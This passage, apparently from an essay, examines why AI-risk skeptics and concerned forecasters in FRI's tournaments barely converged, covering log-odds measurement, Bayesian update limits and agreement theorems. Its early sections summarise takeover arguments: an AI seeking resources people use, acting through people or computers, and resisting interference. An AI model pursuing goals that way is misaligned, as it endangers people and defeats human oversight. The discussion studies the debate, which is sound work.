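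The groups were much further apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

It seems strange to expect powerful AI by 2100 but a takeover only 350 years later. FRI followed up with three skeptics and reviewed the group's written explanations. Some thought the last few percent of tasks would be hard to automate, as they have been with self-driving cars, and would still require people. Others expected machines to lag in physical skills, which matter for controlling resources. They also thought people might decide not to use the technology widely. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that someone would develop powerful AI but society would not deploy it widely, because of cost, coordinated decisions or some other reason.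 The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

Concerned participants saw fewer obstacles. They thought AI systems could act through people or other computers without needing robots, and that AI that matched human researchers would speed up the development of its successors.

The groups also disagreed about what goals such systems would have. Skeptics argued that very few of the goals an AI might have call for killing everybody. One pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but no society has tried to hunt down every cockroach on earth. Concerned participants replied that an AI would not need to hate anyone, because almost any ambitious goal takes resources that people are using, and people might try to interfere. The median forecasts for AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 were 12% in the concerned group and 0.02% among the skeptics, the largest relative gap in the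 survey.

### Slow change or a new species

Rosenberg and colleagues found that these arguments reflected a more general difference in how people think about the future. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary.

The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. New technologies take longer to spread than their promoters expect, and people react to dangers as they appear. The skeptics also distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, because the real world is complicated and often doesn't follow the theory. One cited the fear that computers would fail in 2000.

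The concerned group started from what has happened when a more intelligent species arrived. Humans spread across the world, and large mammals died out on most continents. On this view, if AI becomes much more capable than people, it would be surprising if people carried on as before. The group thought past rates of technological change were a poor guide to something so new, and its members were more willing to rely on arguments with several steps.

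One concerned participant described the difference as "default-success" against "default-failure". A skeptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities. If there are four, each with a 20% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 0.16%. A concerned participant lists the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If there are four, each with a 93% chance, the chance of survival is about 75% and the risk is about 25%. These numbers are illustrative, but they are close to the two groups' medians, and no single step in either list looks unreasonable. Most of the difference comes from the choice of list, which each person makes before considering any particular evidence about AI.

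This helps explain why weeks of discussion had so little effect. A skeptic who gives little weight to theoretical arguments won't be moved much by a better one, and someone who thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies has little reason to update when told again that those technologies spread slowly. The forecasts about alignment fit this account, since an accepted theoretical solution would lower the median concerned participant's forecast to 2% and leave the median skeptic's unchanged. But this result doesn't isolate trust in theory, because a panel chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution counted, and skeptics may have discounted the panel's judgment.

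On the whole, these findings favour the explanation that participants disagree because they have different priors, though the evidence for a difference in worldview is weaker than the evidence on cruxes. The researchers inferred the worldview difference largely from participants' comments and did not check whether the same people divide in the same way on subjects other than AI. They also say they do not know why one person trusts theory and another trusts precedent, but mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. Until someone separates these causes, the worldview difference remains partly a description of the disagreement rather than a full explanation.

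### Participants chosen for disagreeing

FRI picked these people because they disagreed, so the distance between the groups doesn't measure how far apart AI researchers and forecasters are in general. The selection may also have favoured people who were hard to persuade. The skeptics had already had months to hear the case for AI risk in the XPT. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people who could present that side's views clearly, and such people may be unusually settled in those views.

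But selecting people because they disagree doesn't guarantee that they will keep disagreeing. FRI needed a large initial gap to see whether discussion could reduce it, and participants were free to change their forecasts at any time. Each side also had better access to the other's arguments than most people ever get, with moderators to keep the discussion on track. If lack of contact had been the main reason such people disagreed, a median of 80 hours on one side and 31 on the other should have produced more movement. The lack of movement is therefore informative about people with firm views at either end, whose disagreement FRI was trying to explain.

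The study is much less informative about everyone else. It included nobody who started at 5% or who had never thought about the question, and such people might change their views a lot after the same eight weeks.

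## How to measure an update on a very small probability

In the 2023 project, one group's median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the other's from 25% to 20%. Whether these changes count as barely updating depends on how one measures the distance between two probabilities and how much movement to expect from people who started at those numbers.

### The same change on three scales

Measured in percentage points, the gap between the medians fell by about 20%, from 24.90 to 19.88. Nearly all of the drop came from the concerned group, whose median moved 5 points, while the skeptics' median moved 0.02.

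The gap closed by much less on a log-odds scale, which uses the logarithm of each person's odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so a given piece of evidence shifts everyone's log-odds by the same amount, wherever they started. With base-2 logarithms, an increase of one unit doubles the odds.

- At the start, the concerned median had odds of 0.25/0.75 = 0.333 and the skeptical median had odds of 0.001/0.999 = 0.001. The first is 333 times the second, which is 8.38 doublings.
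- At the end, the odds were 0.25 and 0.0012, a factor of 208, or 7.70 doublings.
- The gap therefore closed by 0.68 doublings out of 8.38, or about 8%.

The concerned group contributed 0.42 of those 0.68 doublings and the skeptics 0.26, so the skeptics accounted for about two-fifths of the movement on this scale.

FRI ranked cruxes by a measure of disagreement that combines the absolute and the relative gap, and this measure shows the most convergence of the three.

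| Scale | Gap at the start | Gap at the end | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 24.90 | 19.88 | 20% |
| Log-odds, in doublings | 8.38 | 7.70 | 8% |
| FRI's combined measure, base 2 | 2.09 | 1.53 | 27% |

Percentage points are useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability, but they are a poor measure of whether people responded to an argument. If the median skeptic and the median concerned participant had both doubled their odds of a catastrophe in response to the same evidence, the skeptic would have gone from 0.1% to 0.2% and the concerned participant from 25% to 40%. In percentage points, the skeptic would seem to have ignored the evidence and the two sides would seem to have moved apart, even though both had responded in the same way. For a question about persuasion, 8% is the better figure.

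Log-odds, however, magnify noise among very small probabilities. The skeptic who went from one in a hundred million to one in a million, by their own account with little logic, moved by 6.6 doublings of the odds, while the concerned participant who halved a forecast of 60% moved by 1.8. A forecast of exactly zero has no finite log-odds, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can change it. Some XPT participants answered zero, and *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's forecasts, reports geometric means that exclude those answers.

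### What a group median leaves out

A median works even when some forecasts are zero because it depends only on the order of the answers, but for the same reason it misses most changes of mind. If three skeptics start at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and the first and third both move to 0.1%, two of the three have changed their forecasts tenfold and the median is still 0.1%. Something like this happened in 2023, when five skeptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Averaging each person's change toward the other side is a better way to measure convergence. A group can respond a great deal without converging, so to measure whether people responded at all, one should average the size of the changes and ignore their direction.

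Dropout can shift a median when nobody has changed their mind. If five experts answer 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 10% and the two lowest leave, the median rises from 3% to 6%. Organisers can avoid this by keeping the last forecasts of people who leave, but those people can no longer update, so the median looks too stable. About 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out of the XPT. That would leave about 72 superforecasters, yet Hadshar counts about 88 behind the final AI medians. Those medians therefore almost certainly include forecasts from people who had already left, and may understate how far the remaining participants moved. This problem doesn't affect FRI's finding that few minds changed even among the most active participants.

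Rounding hides larger updates when probabilities are very small. If a skeptic only ever answers 0.1%, 0.5% or 1%, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.5 would raise their actual belief from 0.1% to 0.25%, but they would still write down 0.1%. The same evidence would move a concerned participant from 25% to about 45%, a change that ordinary rounding would not hide.

### How much movement a Bayesian should expect

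A present forecast has to equal the average of possible future forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. This rule, called the martingale property, limited the value of the cruxes, and it also limits how often a skeptic should expect to be persuaded. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 20%, because 0.5% × 20% is already 0.1%, which requires the forecast to fall to zero in every other case.

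If eleven skeptics all start at 0.1%, their own estimates imply at most a 5.5% chance that any of them will ever reach 20%. They should therefore all have predicted that none of them would do so during a study.

The ceiling is much higher for the concerned group. By the same rule, applied to the chance of *no* catastrophe, someone at 25% can give up to a 75% chance of falling to 0.12%, provided that the remaining cases leave them nearly certain of catastrophe. So a concerned participant could have entered the project expecting to come out a skeptic. None of them came close, which suggests they met little evidence they regarded as decisive. The skeptics' failure to reach 20%, however, is unsurprising with or without such evidence.

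These ceilings describe what people should expect given their own beliefs. A concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks unmistakable warning signs would come first, can expect a skeptic to reach 20% about a quarter of the time. The skeptic should expect this at most once in 200 times, and both expectations are consistent with probability theory.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, extend this reasoning from a single jump to a whole history of forecasts. They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero when the person is sure. Their central result is that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in their uncertainty. The proof is short. For a single change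 from *p* to *q*, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The person already knows *p*, and *q* equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. The same is true of every later change, so the sum of the changes also averages zero.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. Half the time the first coin lands tails, and the probability drops to zero, which is a movement of 1/16. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16.

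A skeptic at 0.1% has an uncertainty of 0.000999, which is the total squared movement they should expect between now and the day they learn the answer. Someone at 25% should expect 0.1875, nearly 190 times as much. Over eight weeks, each should expect only the share of that movement that reflects what they expect to learn in that time. A person who thinks two months of discussion can reveal little about the year 2100 should expect to move very little, whether they start at 0.1% or 25%.

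Augenblick and Rabin prove that a study of a single person can't show that the person's beliefs moved too little. Their example is a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe. A perfect Bayesian observer starts at 50% and grows slightly more confident each day without one. If the campaign has enough days and no gaffe occurs, the observer ends up certain after a long series of tiny steps, and the squares of those steps add up to nearly zero.

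Larger samples help, but the 2023 project was too small. For the practical version of their test, Augenblick and Rabin recommend using data with a total movement of at least 3. Each person's uncertainty is at most 0.25, so the eleven concerned participants' expected movement could total at most 2.75. The skeptics' initial forecasts averaged 0.54%, which adds at most 0.06. Even if all 22 had learned for certain whether the catastrophe would happen, the expected total would have been below the recommended minimum. The participants were also forecasting the same event while reading the same news. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, which would look like a predictable drift if the changes were independent. But several of the six were reacting to the same change in public attention, so their changes are closer to one observation than to six.

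Where data are plentiful, people tend to move their estimates too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 forecasters who answered questions about nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found about 20% more movement than a Bayesian should show. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If the same were true of arguments about extinction, weak arguments should have produced too much movement, and the participants' stability would need another explanation. They may have judged the other side's arguments to have no force, rather than a little.

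Small changes alone are therefore not evidence of irrationality, but the initial gap between the groups, which persisted to the end, still needs explaining. A skeptic at 0.1% who gave even a 1% chance that 25% was the right number, and otherwise kept to 0.1%, would arrive at about 0.35%. After two months of seeing the other group's forecasts and reasons, the median skeptic was at 0.12%. To stay that low, a skeptic has to be almost sure that the other side's opinion carries no information, and it is fair to ask where that confidence comes from.

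### Asking for odds instead of percentages

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that a forecast of 0.1% or 5% reflects a belief the person held before being asked. A survey that FRI ran alongside the XPT gives some reason to doubt this. The 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten examples of events with known chances, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for AI extinction.

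The first is a drop by a factor of 750,000 and the second a drop by a factor of 600,000. Changing the format moved the public's median for AI by about 19 doublings, more than twice the gap between the skeptics and the concerned group.

FRI introduced the odds format and the examples together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered. The odds format may make people think of lotteries and freak accidents, while percentages make them think of elections and weather forecasts. Or the examples, several of which were extremely unlikely events, may have lowered the answers. To separate the two effects, a survey would need to give the same list of rare events to two groups, one in percentages and the other in odds, and do the same with a list of common events for two more groups.

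Tournament participants were probably less affected by the format, because most of the experts had thought about their numbers before and superforecasters work with probabilities all the time. But even a much smaller effect could matter. A tenfold shift in only one group's answers would account for the whole eightfold gap in the XPT between AI experts and superforecasters on extinction by 2100. The format could not explain why people failed to update, as long as they used the same one for their first and last forecasts.

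Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, notes that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but overweight them once asked to think about the possibility. After the tournament, FRI planned to measure how well people can tell one tiny probability from another. It would check whether well-paid top forecasters avoid contradicting themselves about very unlikely events, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true chances. FRI was also testing new ways of asking for such probabilities. One idea was to name a comparison event, such as a lightning strike, and ask only whether the risk in question is higher or lower. FRI had no results to report yet, but the question matters for policy. According to Morris, some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters can't distinguish 0.000001% from 0.001%, governments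 should treat the first as if it were the second.

The definition of the outcome also makes updates harder to measure. For the XPT's threshold of 5,000 survivors to be met, 99.99994% of a population of eight billion would have to die. A reader replying to Morris suspected that many forecasters had in mind losses of 99% to 99.99%, which would leave between 800,000 and 80 million people alive. Those who did may have honestly estimated the probability of that outcome instead of the one the XPT defined.

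### Do the numbers express beliefs?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

Induction needs a set of similar past events. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but the usual comparisons for AI, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, are little help in estimating whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deduction needs a reliable model. Astronomers have one for asteroids, because they can work out how frequency falls with size from thousands of small impacts and use physics to calculate what size would be catastrophic. Nobody has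 an equivalent for technology and politics. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that the estimates of the 75th-percentile AI expert and the 25th-percentile superforecaster in the XPT differed by a factor of at least 100.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's ordinary track record, normally a reason to trust their judgment, cannot reveal skill with rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that they never go below 1%. They estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart with a logarithmic score. This figure assumes that the two forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, a rough calculation gives about 100,000, of which about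 1,000 would have a true chance below 1%. That is a large number of questions, but not an impossible one. The more serious obstacle is that skill at forecasting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

One response is to forecast smaller harms that people can observe. In a *Financial Times* column of September 2026, Tim Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast losses caused by AI. The losses range from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses can give the forecasters a track record, but someone still has to argue that this record is evidence of how well they forecast the largest ones. Harford also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

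Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters are good at responding to evidence, but say that on AI extinction "there is little evidence that can change one's beliefs one way or another". If they are right, this would explain the lack of updating in the XPT, because people would keep their priors. Karger and colleagues concede part of their argument by acknowledging limits on what even skilled forecasters can do with "rare or unprecedented events".

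In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that a person can put a probability on a unique event, but they object to governments treating that probability as the output of a tested method. They reissued the essay more than two years later with a new introduction. In it they judge current estimates to be no more rigorous than those of 2024, but say they do not think forecasters mean to mislead. Narayanan advises FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects repeated forecasts about AI from experts, and considers it extremely valuable.

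Forecasters who defend stating such numbers reply that avoiding them only makes the same judgments harder to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, a claim that seems to require some view of how large the risk is under each policy. Words such as "unlikely" or "negligible" also mean very different things to different readers. And a change in a forecast when a tournament is repeated may reflect new information. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. That example shows that numbers are useful when news keeps arriving and the question resolves, which Narayanan and Kapoor don't dispute.

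A better argument for the defenders is that forecasters can check their numbers against each other even when no outcome will show whether they were right. Suppose someone puts extinction from AI at one in a million. They also give a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The attack scenario alone then contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times their stated total. At least one of the three numbers must be wrong, and someone who had only said "very unlikely" would not have found the conflict. Consistent numbers can still be inaccurate, but numbers that only expressed a mood would often fail this check.

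The results of the exchanges also fit badly with the idea that the numbers are arbitrary. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that where evidence is scarce, forecasters will start from published medians and the range of estimates may narrow. XPT participants saw other teams' forecasts before making their final ones. People with no real view of their own could easily have drifted toward those forecasts, but participants mostly didn't. The exact figure may mean little, since a superforecaster who wrote 0.4% might have been equally happy with 0.1% or 1%. But working in mixed teams with people who gave much higher numbers did not persuade the typical superforecaster to write 3%.

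## Theorems that predict agreement, and the assumptions they need

Most participants in FRI's two exchanges saw estimates far above or below their own and kept their own. Economists have proved theorems that rule out such persistent disagreement under certain assumptions. At least one of those assumptions must have failed in the exchanges, and the explanation for the stalemate depends on which one.

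### What Aumann proved

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people have seen entirely different evidence. The proof takes only a few lines once the definitions are in place.

The definitions start from a list of states, each a full description of how the world might be, including what each person knows. A person's information partition divides the states into cells, and the person can't tell apart states in the same cell. An event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end.

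Suppose there are nine equally likely states, and some event happens only in states 3 and 4. Ana can tell whether the true state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. Ben can tell whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} or {9}. The true state is 1. Ana knows only that it is 1, 2 or 3, so she gives the event a probability of 1/3. Ben knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he gives it 1/2.

Each can work out the other's number. Ana knows that Ben is in his first cell. Ben knows that Ana is in her first or second cell, and she would say 1/3 in either. So they share a prior and know each other's posteriors, but still disagree. The theorem allows this because the posteriors are not common knowledge. As far as Ben knows, the state could be 4. If it were, Ana would know only that it was 4, 5 or 6, so for all she knew Ben could be in his second cell, where he would say zero. Ben therefore doesn't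 know that Ana knows his number. Aumann makes the same point with a four-state example.

The proof starts from the true state and joins all of Ana's and Ben's cells that connect to it through a chain of overlaps. The resulting block is the smallest set of states that both can commonly know to contain the true state. (In the example, the block contains all nine states.) If it is common knowledge that Ana's posterior is some number *q*, she must have that posterior in every one of her cells inside the block. Her cells fill the block exactly, so the probability of the event given the whole block is an average of her posteriors in those cells, and is therefore also *q*. The same reasoning applies to Ben's posterior. Under a single prior, the event has only one probability given the block, so their posteriors must be equal.

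The last step needs the common prior. With two different priors, the same block can have two different probabilities, and the argument fails.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging numbers

Ana and Ben can still reach agreement by talking. In 1982, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two people who share a prior and take turns announcing their probabilities must eventually agree, provided the number of states is finite. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), the two recall that when they were students, neither they nor their adviser, Kenneth Arrow, could believe Aumann's paper. In the example, the conversation goes like this.

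1. Ana says 1/3. She would have said zero in states 7, 8 and 9, so those are ruled out, though Ben knew that already.
2. Ben says 1/2. He would have said zero in states 5 and 6, so those are ruled out too.
3. Ana says 1/3 again. In state 4, she would have known after Ben's announcement that the event had happened, and would have said 1. State 4 is now ruled out.
4. Ben is left with states 1, 2 and 3, and says 1/3.

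Ana gave the same number twice, but Ben moved from 1/2 to 1/3 after hearing it the second time, because he learned that his own number had not surprised her.

The conversation can look even more like a deadlock if the event happens in states 1, 5 and 9 instead. The announcements then run 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/3, 1/3. Ana never changes her number, and Ben repeats his once before jumping to hers. Every announcement before the jump, except Ana's first, rules out at least one state. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two people can repeat different numbers for any number of rounds before one suddenly adopts the other's.

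In their later paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite list of alternating probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfect Bayesians with a common prior. The sole exception is a list in which someone claims certainty, by saying 0 or 1, and the other person doesn't immediately agree. So an outsider who sees only the XPT forecasts, with at most three rounds of revision after the first, can't prove from the lack of movement that anyone was irrational. The exception may apply to the XPT participants who put the risk of extinction at exactly zero. If they meant it literally, anyone who saw their answers and trusted them should have gone to zero as well. More likely, they were rounding and nobody took their zeros as proof that extinction was impossible.

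This result doesn't make it likely that the deadlock in the XPT was rational. The constructed conversations depend on each person knowing exactly what the other would have said in every other state. A superforecaster who reads "3%" doesn't know this about the person who wrote it. Wei Dai, in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* (2009), doubts that people could make these inferences except in very simple cases, because one mistake would invalidate every inference after it. He thinks it is much easier for people to tell each other what they know.

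A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann gives the example of a coin for which every possible bias is equally likely. Someone who has seen one toss land heads should put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail should also say 2/3, though they have seen four times as many tosses. An AI expert's 3% could likewise come from years of relevant work or from a single argument. Participants in FRI's exchanges did give their reasons, which should have made agreement easier than in the theorem, where people share only their probabilities.

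Agreement also doesn't guarantee that people have pooled what they know. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a review of the 1982 paper of that name, gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in private and estimate the chance that the results match. Each would say 1/6 whatever they had rolled, so they could repeat their estimates forever without learning anything. If they told each other their rolls, they would know the answer at once. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) proves that agreement does bring accuracy when the two people's information is substitutable, meaning roughly that each piece is less useful to someone who already has the other. The dice are the opposite case, since neither roll helps without the other.

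Accuracy here also means accuracy relative to the shared prior. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) states Aumann's theorem for a prior that is common "and correct". Two people with the same mistaken prior would also agree, so even complete convergence in the XPT would not have shown that the participants were right.

### How long agreement should take

Two people who share a prior might still run out of time before they agree. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's results in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) persuaded him that this is not the real reason honest people disagree, though he had initially suspected it was.

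He considered two people who take turns stating their estimates, and proved that they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to get within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. This limit doesn't depend on how much either person knows. If they say only whether their estimates are higher than, lower than or about the same as an outsider with the same prior would expect, the limit is larger by a constant factor.

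This follows from how the square of a person's estimate, averaged over all the states, changes as they learn. The average grows because their estimates spread out towards 0 and 1, but it can never exceed 1. As long as the two people are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message raises the larger of their two averages by more than δε², which can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

The bound is 1/(0.1 × 0.05²), or 4,000 messages, for agreement within five percentage points with at least 90% probability. This guarantees almost nothing for the XPT, because the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' median of 3% are less than three points apart, so they agreed by this standard before the tournament ended. Forecasts of 0.001% and 4.9% would also count as agreement, although their odds differ by a factor of about 5,000.

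The allowance for exceptions weakens the guarantee further. Suppose two people share a prior of 0.1% for extinction. By the martingale property, each can end up above 5% in at most 2% of cases, so they are within five points of each other at least 96% of the time before they talk. The cases that matter, in which one of them has seen alarming evidence, can all fall within the allowed exceptions.

Requiring agreement within a tenth of a percentage point, with the same 10% allowance, raises the bound to ten million messages. The bound is lower for rare events. If the shared prior is *p*, the average in Aaronson's proof starts at *p*² or higher and can't exceed *p*, so the bound falls to *p*(1 − *p*)/(δε²). With a prior of 1%, that is 99,000 messages. These are upper limits, and many pairs would finish much sooner. Aaronson constructs cases in which repeatedly stating estimates takes nearly 1/ε²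 messages, while a better-designed exchange needs only two.

The bound is more informative for the 2023 project, where the medians finished about 20 points apart. Agreement within ten points, again with a 10% allowance, takes at most 1,000 messages. Participants restated their forecasts far less often than that, but they had two months of written discussion and video calls, and one good explanation can convey more than many bare numbers. For groups, Aaronson's bound grows in proportion to the number of people if everyone can reach everyone else directly. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends his framework to agents who start without a common prior, but they must first exchange messages to build one.

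Calculation is a greater obstacle to agreement than conversation. Aaronson shows that people with limited computing power could imitate perfect Bayesians so well that nobody could tell the difference from the transcript. But the work grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion when δ and ε are both 10%, and he accepts that the procedure isn't practical. Still, the length of the conversation alone can't easily explain why the participants failed to agree, and Aaronson came to think the same of disagreement in general.

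### Cowen and Hanson on honest disagreement

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson (2004) imagine John and Mary at neighbouring windows as a car speeds away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If each wants the truth and believes the other would reach the same conclusion from the same information, neither has any reason to favour their own impression just because it is theirs. If Mary has better eyesight, both should give her impression more weight. If they don't know whose eyesight is better, they should pool what they know about that too.

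They argue that this reasoning still holds when people are far from Aumann's ideal. John and Mary need not be certain that they heard each other correctly or that the other is honest. Each person's estimate is then a weighted average of what they would think if something had gone wrong and what they would think if nothing had. If they would agree when nothing had gone wrong, their estimates can't differ by more than the larger of the two probabilities they assign to something having gone wrong.

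This limit is loose when applied to the gaps in FRI's results. The 2.6-point gap in the XPT requires only that somebody put the chance of a problem at 2.6% or more, and the 20-point gap in 2023 requires 20%. Few people would be surprised if a participant doubted the other side that much. The limit is much stricter for a skeptic who thought a trouble-free conversation would end at 20%. To stay at 0.12%, that skeptic would have to be 99.4% sure that something had gone wrong. But the skeptics presumably expected a trouble-free conversation to end near their own number, and the concerned group expected it to end near theirs.

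Cowen and Hanson also describe a test that doesn't require knowing anyone's evidence. If two people share a prior, whoever has just spoken should expect the other's next estimate to equal their own, on average. A concerned participant who says 25% should expect the skeptic's reply to average 25%. The reply might be 15% or 40%, but the speaker should not be able to predict whether it will be above or below 25%. Cowen and Hanson point out that people usually can predict whether the other person's opinion will be above or below their own. In FRI's 2023 project, anyone who knew which group an opponent belonged to could have guessed the direction of the reply.

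Cowen and Hanson think the theorem's conditions usually fail because most people believe they reason better than others. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. People whose priors favour themselves in this way can disagree forever. But they disapprove of such self-confidence in others, so they are breaking a standard they profess. In this sense, Cowen and Hanson call typical disagreements dishonest. They don't mean that people lie about their opinions, and they think people usually miss the inconsistency because they deceive themselves.

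Disagreement is hard to justify even for people with limited brainpower. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers people who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but can't do all the calculations. If they accept a few simple consistency rules, they can knowingly disagree about the world only if they also disagree about how large someone's average error is. Private information about the world has no bearing on that average, so the underlying dispute is about who reasons worse.

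This fairly describes much of the 2023 discussion, in which each side thought the other had a poor method. But it doesn't follow that either side was deceiving itself. The professors had little feedback on how they compared with their colleagues, whereas superforecasters have years of scored questions behind them, so their confidence in their general judgment is partly earned. Their record doesn't support extending that confidence to the year 2100. Whether someone should defer to an equally able opponent is a separate question, and the theorems don't answer it for people whose priors differ.

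### The dispute over the common prior

Cowen and Hanson treat most of Aumann's assumptions as unnecessary, but not the assumption that people share a common prior, because people who can rationally hold different priors can rationally disagree forever.

The economist John Harsanyi held that people who had always received exactly the same information would have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann noticed that his own theorem could count against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree strongly. He didn't think this settled the matter, because people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky had also suggested to him that people disregard unpleasant information.

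Stephen Morris (1995) argues against requiring a common prior by asking why economists treat tastes as personal but probabilities as shared. In Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice, economists derive both from a person's choices. Nobody thinks that someone who prefers tea must have received different information from someone who prefers coffee. Savage's theory gives no more reason to think so about two people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 10%, as long as each person's choices are consistent.

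In 1998, Faruk Gul objected to the idea of a "prior stage", a moment before anyone has learned anything. In Ana and Ben's example, this is when both give each state a probability of one in nine. Real people never went through such a moment. A superforecaster and an AI researcher have the beliefs they have now, and a theorist who models those beliefs as updates from a shared starting point needs a reason to think their starting points were the same. Aumann published a reply the same year.

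Aaronson reached a similar position by elimination. He found that the need for long conversations was not a major barrier to agreement, and concluded that the common prior assumption is "fundamentally misguided" as a way to understand disagreement. When five-year-olds go to Sunday school, he writes, the lessons help form their priors rather than update a shared prior over the world's religions.

Defenders of the common prior respond by asking where the different priors came from. If a teacher or a career gave two people different priors, then they had the same prior before that influence, and their current "priors" are posteriors based on different experiences. Tracing the differences back far enough leads to genes. A person who learned that a different gene would have given them the opposite opinion about AI might well question how much to trust their own.

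Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, turned this worry into a theorem. He asks each person to imagine not yet knowing which prior they will get and to form beliefs, which he calls a pre-prior, about how people come by their priors. Suppose a coin toss at birth makes one twin trust theory and the other trust precedent. The result of the toss is not evidence about AI, so learning it should not change either twin's estimate of the risk, and both should end up with the same estimate. To keep different priors, each must believe that the process that produced their own was connected to the truth in a way that the other's was not. Bayesians who agree closely enough about where their priors came from must therefore have the same priors.

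Under this argument, people can have different priors only if they also disagree about the origins of those priors and have some grounds for thinking their own origins were better. The post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* calls the argument "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration. A natural objection is that people can only use their own standards to judge how they acquired those standards. If a modern doctor had been raised in a medieval village, they would have had worse beliefs about medicine, but the doctor can regard those beliefs as mistaken without moving toward them. Hanson's condition seems stricter, because it requires a single set of beliefs that covers both upbringings.

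The 2023 participants could have had the kind of dispute Hanson requires. A skeptic might say that scored forecasting had taught them to distrust dramatic predictions, and that the other side had learned nothing comparable from reading essays about superintelligence. A concerned participant might answer that forecasters had learned their habits on questions where little ever changes. Evidence could bear on both claims, since each is about whether a certain background leads people to accurate beliefs. But Rosenberg and colleagues also mention personality and social incentives as possible sources of the difference. If personality were the main source, neither side would have an obvious reason to prefer its own starting point, and Hanson's argument would give them reason to move closer together.

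### Which assumptions failed in the two exchanges

None of the theorem's conditions held exactly. Some came close enough that their failure can't explain much.

| Assumption | XPT, 2022 | Adversarial collaboration, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is forecasting the same event | Mostly, though some may have pictured more than 5,000 survivors | Mostly, with a detailed definition of collapse |
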